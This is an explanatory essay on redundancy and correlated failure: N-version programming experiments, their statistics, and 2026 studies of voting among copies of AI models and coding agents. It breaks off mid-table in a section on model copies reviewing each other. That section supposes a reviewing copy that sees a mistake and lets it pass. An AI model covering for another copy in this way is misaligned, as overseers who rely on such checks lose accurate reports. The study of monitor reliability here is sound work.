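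Twenty-seven students wrote the programs in Pascal, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. All worked from the same specification, which the researchers had revised after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another and answered their questions by email. If a question revealed a flaw in the specification, they sent the answer to everyone.

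Each student had 15 worked examples for debugging. The finished program then had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Each program got a different set of tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from all of them.

The researchers ran the accepted programs on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Each input stood for an unusual radar event. If such an event happened every ten minutes, a million inputs would represent about 20 years of use.

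The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and the worst failed on 9,656, just under 1 per cent. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* calculates from the individual failure rates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. Chance would typically move that figure by about 11 either way, so it cannot explain the difference.

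| Number of programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

The inputs on which three or more programs failed are even harder to reconcile with independence. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, we would expect fewer than one such input, but there were 704.

All the shared faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, which suggests that bad habits learned at one university were not the cause. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together on 325 inputs, when about two would be expected if their failures were independent.

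The published counts also give an average value of r. Across all pairs of programs, when one failed, the other also failed about 1.8 per cent of the time, which is about 35 times the rate of roughly 0.05 per cent that independence predicts. A second program would still have covered about 98 per cent of the first one's failures. An identical copy would have covered none. The rate varied widely between pairs, and when the Irvine program in the pair above failed, its Virginia counterpart also failed about 35 per cent of the time.

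### How the programmers went wrong

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Some of the faults that occurred in only one program were ordinary slips. One programmer forgot to set a function's result on one path through the function, so it returned whatever was already in that memory location, which caused 607 failures. Another typed the wrong index in a list of coordinates, which caused 1,297 failures.

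The shared faults were mostly subtler. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles. This is true in exact arithmetic, but the programs compared numbers to limited precision, and the cosine hardly changes for angles near zero. The cosines of 0.001 and 0.002 radians, for example, both round to 1.00000.

More than one programmer also mishandled the test for whether three points lie on a straight line. The points are in line when the angle measured at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and these programmers forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 times because of this and another only 37 times, but the first failed on every input where the second did.

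Programs that shared a mistake did not always fail together. The error with cosines caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of the four programs, but it made more than one of them fail on the same input only eight times. In other cases, faults in seemingly unrelated parts of two programs caused them to fail together. Counting shared mistakes is therefore a poor substitute for running the programs and counting shared failures.

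Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are simply harder, so different people go wrong in the same places. When they asked the students which parts had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar. Knight and Leveson also thought compilers and testing might catch individual slips more easily than common misconceptions, leaving a higher proportion of shared faults in the finished programs.

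### The dispute over the experiment

Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment repeatedly over the next few years. Knight and Leveson quoted their objections and answered them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Most of the objections were about method. Avizienis argued that N-version programming was a rigorous process, and that the experiment had measured only "casual" programming by students. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed his published definition and isolated their programmers as he had, and that his experiments had used students too. Their programs also failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They admitted that professionals might produce different results, but saw no reason to expect fewer coincident failures. One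 participant with more than ten years of professional experience had made errors that coincided with those of a student with none.

Joseph considered 200 acceptance tests far too few. Knight and Leveson explained that these were only an entry check, which came after the students had tested their own programs. Joseph was right that the check was weak, since a program that fails on 7 inputs in 10,000 has only about a 13 per cent chance of failing any of 200 tests. More tests would have removed more faults, but it isn't clear that they would have removed the shared ones. In another study, Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that cause correlated failures.

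The critics also cited their own UCLA experiment with six programs, in which testers removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair among those faults. Knight and Leveson answered that nobody had tested those programs for independent failures. They added that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages, compared with six for theirs, because it prescribed so many of the algorithms that it left little room for diversity.

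Joseph objected to the definition of failure, arguing that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if a majority of its versions produce similar errors. If their wrong answers all differ, the voter can at least detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which gives no answer when it needs to has still failed. Joseph is right about systems that can stop safely, such as the Gothenburg railway, which could turn its signals red, while Knight and Leveson are right about systems that can't, such as a rocket in flight.

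Later experiments partly supported both sides. NASA and four universities, with Kelly among the researchers, produced 20 programs for an aircraft's inertial measurement system, and their failures were not independent either. Bishop's statistically unbiased estimate is that voting among three programs reduced failures by a factor of only four, although the figures in Knight and Leveson's reply imply a factor of about 30. In a later flight-control experiment that used a stricter version of Avizienis's process, Bishop reports a factor of about 13 and only two similar faults among 12 programs, neither of which appeared in more than two programs. The critics were therefore right that a better process can reduce shared faults. This is consistent with Knight and Leveson's conclusion, which was only that independence did not hold for the program they studied.

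Bishop raised a further problem, which he called error masking. Suppose that a condition is true if any one of several checks is true. A program that gets one check wrong will still give the right answer whenever another check is true, so its mistake shows only when all the others are false. Let P₀ be the probability of that. If two programs make internal errors independently, with probabilities a and b, their visible failure rates are aP₀ and bP₀. They fail visibly together with probability abP₀, so the dependency factor is

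abP₀ / (aP₀ × bP₀) = 1/P₀.

If P₀ is 0.01, the programs fail together 100 times as often as you would expect from their visible failure rates if they failed independently, even though their programmers made unrelated mistakes. The missile task contains many conditions of this kind, and Bishop thought it might be close to a worst case, which is a good reason not to apply the experiment's figures to other tasks. The assumption of independence is still wrong, because a voter receives the visible answers, and failures in those are correlated.

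No experiment could have established independence for the most critical systems. Butler and Finelli gave the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in ten million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably not produce a coincident failure, so engineers might conclude that the versions were independent. Their estimate of the system's failure rate would then be hundreds of times too low.

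### Why people working separately fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically that programs written separately do not necessarily fail independently. They considered all the versions programmers might write for a given specification. Let θ(x) be the probability that a version chosen at random from these fails on input x. If θ(x) is high, x is a hard input, on which many programmers go wrong.

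1. Take one particular input x and choose two versions separately. Each fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)².
2. In use, the input varies. Averaging over all inputs, according to how often each occurs, gives the probability that both versions fail, which is E[θ²].
3. In the same way, a single version fails with probability E[θ]. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together with probability (E[θ])².
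4. The difference between the two results is E[θ²] − (E[θ])². This is the variance of θ, the average squared distance between θ and its mean.

A variance cannot be negative, so on average two versions fail together at least as often as independence predicts. They fail together exactly as often as independence predicts only if every input is equally hard.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two equally likely conditions, under which the probability of failure is 0.4 and 0.6. A single version fails half the time, so independence predicts that two will fail together with probability 0.25. The actual probability is

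(0.4² + 0.6²) / 2 = (0.16 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.26.

The gap is small because the two conditions are almost equally hard. In most software, nearly all inputs are easy and a few are very hard. Suppose that 999 inputs in a thousand cause no version to fail, but the remaining one causes half of all versions to fail. A single version then fails with probability 0.0005, and two fail together with probability 0.001 × 0.5² = 0.00025. If their failures were independent, the probability of both failing would be 0.0005² = 0.00000025, a thousand times lower.

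The versions in this example tend to fail together even if the programmers never communicate, read the same book or copy each other's work. If one version fails, we know that the input was hard, so the second version is more likely to fail too. Here r is one half. For copies of a single program, θ(x) can only be 0 or 1, because either all the copies fail on an input or none do. Then θ² equals θ, so r is 1, as it practically was for the overflow on Flight 501.

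When versions vote, adding more of them makes a correct majority more likely on inputs where fewer than half of all versions fail, and less likely where more than half fail. In one example with invented figures, Eckhardt and Lee found that voting among five versions made failures about a hundred times rarer. If the versions had failed independently, voting would have made failures more than 100,000 times rarer. In another example, some inputs caused at least half of all versions to fail, so no number of versions could bring the failure rate below five in a million.

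### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the versions come from the same population, so an input that is hard for one team is equally hard for another. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. If the teams use different methods A and B, each method has its own θ, and two versions fail together with probability

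E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the versions fail together less often than independence predicts. If we reverse the second team's difficulties in the previous example, method A fails with probability 0.4 on the first input and 0.6 on the second, while method B fails with probability 0.6 on the first and 0.4 on the second. The probability that both fail is then 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 on either input, which is below the 0.25 that independence predicts.

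A positive covariance seems more likely in practice. Even then, according to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, the Eckhardt–Lee result is the worst case. This is because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, so θ_A θ_B never exceeds the average of θ_A² and θ_B². If the two methods are about equally good, mixing them should on average do no harm and may help.

Bishop describes an experiment on nuclear reactor protection in which some pairs of faults made both programs fail together less often than independent faults would have. A function in one program always produced a 1 when it failed, and the matching function in the other program always produced a 0 when it failed, so at least one of them always gave the right answer. The programmers had not planned this, and planning it would be difficult.

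Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Design Diversity*, noted that developers had no well-founded guidance on which differences in method would make failures less correlated. They also argued that even a strong form of diversity would probably leave some positive correlation. In their example, a reactor has two protection systems, one measuring temperature and the other pressure. The systems use different data and software, but the same events may still be difficult for both. Without extensive tests of the complete system, engineers had no practical way to measure the correlation.

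### The experiment repeated with coding agents

For a long time, cost limited experiments of this kind because every extra version needed another programmer. A coding agent, which combines an AI model with software that lets it write files and run programs, can produce a version cheaply. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the missile experiment with agents in place of students.

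The experiment used five agent systems (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode) with 23 models between them. Each model had to write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, making 69 attempts in all. The agents received the original specification, 15 worked examples and the function for comparing numbers, but no suggested algorithm. Forty-eight programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. Of the rest, 12 were never delivered in the required form, five crashed immediately and four gave wrong answers.

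The researchers ran the 48 programs on one million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115.36 expected if the programs failed independently. The table compares these results with those of the 1986 experiment. The 1986 figure for groups of three follows from the published counts of coincident failures.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
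|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program, in a million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 127 | about 115 |
| Average failures of a group of three, by majority vote | about 37 | 131 |

Most of the coincident failures came from two of the 15 conditions, both of which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. To check this, a program should find the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many of the programs instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. For a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees, the two circles are the same. For a long, flat triangle, the circumcircle can be much larger. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5,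 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. A program that makes this mistake will report that they do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation fits a smaller group of failures, in which the specification allowed two ways of comparing an angle with a threshold that are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. It fits the circle error less well, because whether three points fit inside a circle has a definite answer, and the programs took a mathematical shortcut that is sometimes wrong. The circle error is closer to the students' mistakes in 1986, which Knight and Leveson did not blame on the specification.

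Changing the language or the agent helped less than one might hope. Error correlation, written ρ, measures how far two programs err on the same inputs: 0 means no linear association, and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same inputs. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, ρ was exactly 1 for 34 of the 52 pairs from the same agent system and for 87 of the 158 pairs from different ones. That is 65 per cent against 55 per cent. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, the agents were nominally different but often found the same inputs hard. (Whether voters drawn from several models do better than voters from one is a separate question, taken up in the next section.)

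### Why voting still helped

Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three from the 48 programs, 17,296 in all, and took each group's majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. The vote never failed in 11,844 of the groups (68 per cent), but the worst groups failed on 419 inputs.

The published totals fit a simple explanation exactly, although the paper does not set it out in this way. Suppose that 18 of the 48 programs all failed on the same 419 inputs, and that two other programs shared ten different failures. A group of three then gets all 419 inputs wrong if it contains at least two of the 18. There are 153 ways to choose two of the 18 and 30 other programs to complete the group, plus 816 groups made up entirely of the 18, so the total is

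153 × 30 + 816 = 5,406 groups.

Another 46 groups contain the two programs that share ten failures. This leaves 17,296 − 5,406 − 46 = 11,844 groups that never fail, the same number that Ron and colleagues found. The average, 130.99, also matches theirs.

This shows how voting can help even when failures are strongly correlated. The average program failed 387 times, about 157 of them on the 419 shared inputs and about 230 on other inputs. Voting removed almost all the failures on other inputs, including some 10,000 by the worst program, because other programs rarely failed on the same ones. It removed only about a sixth of the failures on the shared inputs. On each of those, 18 of the 48 programs failed (θ = 0.375), so a random group of three had a wrong majority 31 per cent of the time. Groups of five would still have had one about 27 per cent of the time.

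A system with a safe fallback could benefit much more from the same programs by comparing their answers instead of voting. One correct program in a group of three is enough to cause a disagreement. On the 419 inputs, only the 816 groups made up entirely of the 18 programs, less than 5 per cent of all groups, would have agreed on the wrong answer. During development, engineers could also investigate each disagreement and correct the program at fault.

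The agents' programs were individually better than the students', but voting improved them less. Voting reduced average failures by a factor of about three, compared with about 19 in 1986, because a single mistake accounted for so many of the agents' failures. Littlewood and colleagues had earlier found conflicting evidence on whether better programs gain more from voting. The more reliable programs seemed to gain more in the 1986 data, but in the NASA experiment voting helped less in conditions where the individual programs were more reliable.

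Ron and colleagues call their result the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. It is good evidence that a group of three programs beats one picked at random. But 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so the more practical comparison is with a single program that was tested and corrected using the effort needed to write the other two. The experiment did not include that comparison. Knight and Leveson made the same criticism of most 1980s experiments, including their own.

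The repetition also used only one specification, a rather unusual one with a lot of geometry. The specification has been public for decades, so it, or programs written for it, may have been in the models' training data. Many of the models came from the same few companies and were probably trained on much of the same text. Finally, each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program, so we can't tell whether an agent that confused the two circles would do so again on a second attempt.

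## Voting among copies of one AI model

Running several copies of one AI model and taking the majority answer is a form of identical redundancy. The copies all have the same weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model responds. Unlike the two inertial reference units on Ariane 5, the copies can answer the same question differently, so one can be wrong while the others are right.

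### What copies share and what can differ

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses its weights to calculate how likely each possible token is to come next, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Near zero, the software nearly always picks the most likely token, so copies given the same prompt write much the same answer. At higher settings the answers vary more, and one copy may get a calculation wrong that the others get right.

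All the copies share whatever produces those probabilities. If the training data contained a popular misconception or lacked a fact, every copy has the same weakness. The copies also share habits from later training, when developers reward some kinds of answer over others. Operators can vary the prompt, the context (the documents and earlier messages a copy works from) and the tools, such as a search engine or a calculator. As with data diversity, this helps only if the change affects whatever causes the error. A search engine can supply a missing fact, but rewording the question probably can't.

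Eckhardt and Lee's θ(x) is the probability of failing on input x. It could only be 0 or 1 for the inertial reference units, but it can take any value from 0 to 1 for a copy of a model, so the copies are statistically more like separately written programs than like copies of one program. Voting therefore corrects occasional mistakes, but it makes a wrong answer even more likely on questions the model usually gets wrong.

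Copies of some models hardly ever disagree. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) tested how well models emulate individual people's votes, with five runs for each person. Anthropic's Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99 per cent of the people, and Meta's Llama did so for 84 to 90 per cent. Using five runs instead of one brought no statistically significant improvement in representing the worst-served group of voters.

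### A vote on easy and hard questions

Suppose that every question has two possible answers and that a model finds some questions much harder than others. On 80 per cent of questions, a copy is right 95 per cent of the time. On the remaining 20 per cent it is right only 20 per cent of the time, perhaps because a common misconception makes the wrong answer look better. A single copy therefore scores

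0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80.

By the earlier formula for three voters, 3p² − 2p³, with p now the probability of a right answer, the majority is right on 99.3 per cent of the easy questions and 10.4 per cent of the hard ones. The vote scores

0.8 × 0.993 + 0.2 × 0.104 ≈ 0.815.

Someone who knew only that the model scores 80 per cent and assumed that its copies err independently would put p = 0.8 into the formula and expect the vote to score 89.6 per cent.

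| Copies voting | Right on easy questions | Right on hard questions | Right overall | Prediction if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.0% | 20.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 10.4% | 81.5% | 89.6% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 5.8% | 81.1% | 94.2% |
| 11 | almost 100% | 1.2% | 80.2% | 98.8% |
| No limit | 100% | 0% | 80.0% | 100% |

A single copy loses four percentage points through slips on easy questions and gains four by sometimes getting a hard question right. Voting among three copies corrects most of the slips and removes only about half of the lucky answers, so the score rises a little. Adding more copies then mostly removes the remaining lucky answers.

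The score returns to exactly 80 per cent only because of the figures chosen here. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule that, as more copies vote, the score approaches the share of questions that one copy gets right more than half the time. If the model were right on 45 per cent of attempts at the hard questions, one copy would score 85 per cent and a very large vote would score 80. If it were right on only 5 per cent of those attempts, one copy would score 77 per cent and a very large vote would still score 80.

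Voting works much better if the model is usually right on every question. A copy that is right 95 per cent of the time on half the questions and 60 per cent of the time on the rest scores 77.5 per cent, but a vote among enough copies can score as close to 100 per cent as we like. Real models sometimes come close to this on reasoning problems, where a copy can make a mistake at any of many steps. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which voting among a model's sampled lines of reasoning improved its accuracy. It also cites one in which taking the median of 30 answers helped weak models a lot but did not help the strongest.

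Operators can instead require the copies to be unanimous and send any disagreement to a person. In the first example, three copies all give the right answer on 68.75 per cent of questions, all give the wrong one on 10.25 per cent, and disagree on 21 per cent. Requiring unanimity halves the number of wrong answers that get through. Still, unanimity is much weaker evidence than it looks, because 13 per cent of the unanimous answers are wrong, compared with 1.5 per cent if the copies erred independently.

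The best number of votes to require depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) works this out with a statistical model fitted to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. Correlated errors can change the best number, and they leave some risk of a wrong decision no matter how large the committee is.

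### The effective number of voters

We can also describe correlated voters by asking how many independent voters they are worth. Score each vote 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let σ² be the variance of a single vote. When we add up N votes, the variance of the total consists of N variances of σ² and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the share of wrong votes:

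σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

For n independent voters it would be σ²/n. The two are equal when

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, borrowed this formula from survey sampling. Neighbours tend to give similar answers, so surveying a hundred people on one street reveals less than surveying a hundred from all over the country. The effective number of voters is N when ρ is 0 and one when ρ is 1. For values of ρ between 0 and 1, it never exceeds 1/ρ, so a thousand voters with ρ = 0.1 count as about ten.

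For copies of one model, ρ depends on how much difficulty varies between questions. It equals the variance of θ divided by the variance of a single vote. The variance of θ is also what made Eckhardt and Lee's programs fail together. In the first example, ρ is 0.09 / 0.16 ≈ 0.56, so three copies are equivalent to 1.4 independent voters, and no number of copies is equivalent to more than 1.8.

The effective number measures how much the share of wrong votes varies, which is only a rough guide to whether the majority is right. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses it to estimate the majority's accuracy, assuming that the share of right votes follows a bell curve. For three copies in the first example, the estimate is 81.4 per cent, which is almost exactly right. For an unlimited number of copies, it is 84.1 per cent, although the true accuracy has fallen back to 80 per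 cent. The estimate can also be too low. In the example with 95 and 60 per cent, the effective number never exceeds 5.7, which gives an estimate of about 94 per cent, but the true accuracy approaches 100 per cent.

### Measurements within and between models

Begin and colleagues tested four small open models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. Each question came with the right answer and one wrong answer. To measure ρ, they ran each model several times without letting the runs influence one another, and compared which questions the runs got wrong.

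| Pairs compared | ρ | Independent voters that ten agents are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of Mistral 7B | 0.833 | 1.2 |
| Two runs of GLM-4 9B | 0.682 | 1.4 |
| Two runs of Qwen2.5 7B | 0.614 | 1.5 |
| Two runs of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.588 | 1.6 |
| Same model, average | 0.679 | 1.4 |
| Different models, average | 0.396 | 2.2 |

By the same formula, two agents from different models are equivalent to 2 / 1.396 ≈ 1.4 independent voters, about the same as ten copies of one model. The figure of 2.2 applies only if all ten agents come from different models. If five ran on Llama and five on Qwen, 20 of the 45 pairs would still be two copies of the same model, and the group would be equivalent to about 1.9 independent voters.

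The researchers also had copies of Llama trade in a simulated prediction market, where the agents bet on answers and the price reflected their combined judgement. A single agent was right 70.2 per cent of the time. Markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents scored between 66.0 and 69.6 per cent, with no clear trend, and the effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5. The agents could see the price before they bet, so they may have influenced one another, but the runs in the table show that they would have shared most of their errors anyway.

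Raising the temperature made the copies' errors less correlated but eventually reduced their accuracy. ρ fell from 0.85 at a temperature of 0.3 to 0.54 at 1.0, with little loss of accuracy. At 1.5 it fell to 0.21, which made ten copies equivalent to 3.4 independent voters, but each copy's accuracy dropped from about 70 to 62 per cent. The errors were more independent partly because the copies made more random mistakes.

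The same applies in reverse to preference optimization, a training step that teaches a model to favour the kinds of answer marked as better in its developers' preference data. Begin and colleagues compared versions of Tulu 3, an open model, from before and after this step. In the version with 70 billion parameters (individual weights), ρ rose from 0.47 to 0.75, so ten copies were equivalent to only 1.3 independent voters, down from 1.9. But accuracy also rose, from 68 to 78 per cent. An operator would surely prefer the more accurate model, even though its copies are worse at correcting one another.

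Giving ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered ρ from 0.60 to 0.44. The market's accuracy was 73 per cent with roles and 70 per cent without, but the uncertainty was about five points either way, so the roles may not have helped. These results all come from rounds of only 50 questions. Begin and colleagues also acknowledge that ρ may be higher on a test built around misconceptions than on other material.

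### Programs from one model or several

Generated code allows a stricter test because a program either passes its tests or fails them. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used 224 programming-contest problems, whereas Ron and colleagues used a single specification. Twelve models tried each problem in five languages with three kinds of prompt, five times per combination, producing about 200,000 programs. The researchers discarded the 41 per cent that failed any of three basic tests, then formed groups of three and five from the rest.

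They judged a group of programs by comparing the gain from voting with the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. In the example of easy and hard questions, voting among three copies gained 1.5 points, compared with 9.6 expected under independence, or about 0.16 of the expected gain (1.5 / 9.6).

| What the programs in a group had in common | Share of the possible gain, groups of three | Groups of five |
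|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different programming languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different kinds of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped most, and changing the prompt hardly helped. The prompts asked for a plain solution, step-by-step reasoning or an unconventional approach. All twelve models achieved more of the possible gain when grouped with other models than with copies of themselves.

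Mixed groups of three, however, were fully correct only 90 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for groups of three from one model. The strongest models supplied more of the same-model groups because more of their programs survived the basic tests. Overall, reliability rose from 88 per cent for one program to 91 per cent for five. The most reliable pairing of models, GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-OSS, reached 97 per cent, but GPT-OSS alone reached 98, which no combination beat. An operator who can identify the strongest model may therefore do better by using it alone.

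Failures coincided more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, than on ordinary tests. This is bad for redundancy because testers easily overlook edge cases, so those are the cases engineers would most like a second program to cover.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. Some shared faults were obvious. In one problem, 254 programs used a method too slow for large inputs, and four models wrote 209 of them. Other shared faults were harder to see. In a problem about which values on a grid are connected, most of the 34 faulty programs relied on totals such as the size of the grid and ignored how the values were arranged, but the 34 programs failed the tests in 16 different patterns. A different set of tests could have made many more of them fail together.

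### Models from different suppliers

Buying models from several companies may add only limited independence, because different models often give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on two public leaderboards, Helm with 71 models and Hugging Face with 349. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On Helm, where each question has three wrong answers, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. On Hugging Face they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 12.7 per cent by chance.

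Models from the same company agreed somewhat more often than models from different companies, but this explained only part of the pattern. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

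*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken a vote. Fifteen models answered multiple-choice questions, and the majority was right on 84.3 per cent of them, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. A majority of fifteen independent voters, each right 75 per cent of the time, would have been right about 98 per cent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but when models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, so the right answer was often outvoted.

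The same limit appears when models judge the work of other models. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61 per cent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, even when all ten agreed. That is better than the prediction-market figures, but the researchers still found shared errors when they compared judges from different model families or judges given different styles of prompt.

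In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast the probability of each of 568 events. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. It was 0.78 after removing questions whose answers might have been in the models' training data.

Tieman and Markou (2026) made the broadest of these comparisons in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, running 38 models on ten sets of questions, five times each. Because a model's supplier is a poor guide to its independence, they looked for a better indicator in the models' ordinary writing. They compressed pairs of texts with a program like those that make zip files. If two texts share many patterns, the compressed pair takes up little more space than one text compressed alone. They also adjusted for similarity that came only from texts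 using the same characters equally often.

They then measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer, on a scale from 0 (no more often than chance) to 1 (as often as possible). The pairs that wrote most alike averaged 0.167, and those that wrote least alike averaged 0.086. The least similar pairs therefore had about half as many excess shared errors, but still more than chance would produce. Differences in what the texts meant had almost no relation to the score. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing models that write differently would improve a vote.

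### Does the agreement depend on the baseline?

Saying that models agree "more than chance" requires knowing how often independent models would agree. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that no neutral figure exists. Their paper reanalyses the same kind of data as the 2025 leaderboard study, which Garg also worked on.

A simple baseline uses only each model's overall accuracy. If two models score p₁ and p₂, they should be both right or both wrong with probability

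p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

For two models that each score 80 per cent, this is 0.68. If both answer the easy and hard questions of the earlier example, they agree in this sense with probability 0.905 on the easy questions and 0.68 on the hard ones, or 0.86 overall. Someone using the simple baseline would find a lot of unexplained agreement, although the models have in common only that they find the same questions hard.

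Jo and colleagues therefore adjusted the baseline for the difficulty of each question, as is standard in educational testing. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs the excess became slightly negative. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

However, researchers have to estimate a question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a misconception, the question looks hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement among them almost vanished. It returned as they added other companies' models, some of which could answer the questions that OpenAI's models got wrong. In the Helm data, they could not tell whether shared difficulty or shared habits explained the agreement. In the Hugging Face data, the models still fell into groups that matched who had made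 them, so Jo and colleagues concluded that some of the similarity was real.

The objection is a good one against claims about why models agree, but it does not make the vote more reliable. In the example of easy and hard questions, a baseline that accounts for difficulty would show no excess agreement, yet three copies would still score 81.5 per cent instead of 89.6. A majority is wrong when most of the voters are wrong, whether because they share a flaw or because the question is hard. Begin and colleagues' values of ρ include the effect of difficulty, which is appropriate for predicting the results of a vote.

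The reason for the agreement matters more when someone wants to improve the vote. Adding a model from another supplier might help if the agreement comes from a quirk of one model family, but not if the question is hard for every available model. Nogueira and colleagues' baseline treats all tests within a category as equally hard, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the shortfall in their groups' gains. This affects their comparison of same-model and mixed groups less, because both are measured against the same baseline on the same problems.

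Spiro's correlation of 0.77 is the figure most susceptible to chance in the events being forecast. He defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. If two sensible forecasters both give an event a 60 per cent chance and it does not happen, both have an error of 0.6, although neither has made a mistake. Such shared errors raise the correlation, but they probably don't explain all of it, because human forecasters on the same platform had only about half the models' average squared error, which suggests that better forecasts were possible. However, the humans could follow the news while a question was open, and the models received only the question and its background.

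### How current the tested models are

Most of these measurements come from models well behind those in use in October 2026. Begin and colleagues' four main models date from 2024 and have only seven to nine billion parameters, and the largest model they tried had 70 billion. Spiro used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which are about two years and several generations old. Kim and colleagues' leaderboards include no models from after early 2025. Nogueira and colleagues included some models from late 2025, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, but left out the largest commercial systems, partly because of cost. Tieman and Markou tested the most recent models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra, which is one generation behind OpenAI's newest.

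It is unclear whether shared errors will become more or less common as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more wrong answers in common. Nogueira and colleagues found that the failures of stronger models overlapped less with those of other models, though copies of one strong model still failed together. The studies measured different things, since the first counted identical wrong choices and the second counted failures on the same test. Errors in the answer keys could also explain some of Kim and colleagues' result, because accurate models would tend to give the same right answer when the key was wrong, and a leaderboard would count that as a shared mistake.

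## Copies that check one another, and the Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Operators can have one copy of a model do the work and a second copy review it, instead of having copies vote. The review fails if the second copy has the same blind spot as the first and doesn't recognize a mistake. It can also fail if the second copy recognizes the mistake but lets it pass because it would have done the same thing in the first copy's place.

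### What a copy misses as a reviewer

The model in the earlier example is right on 95 per cent of easy questions and 20 per cent of hard ones. One copy of it answers 1,000 questions, each with two possible answers. A second copy works out every answer for itself and objects whenever its answer differs from the first copy's.

| Questions | Errors by the first copy | Caught by the second | Missed |
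|---|---|---|---|
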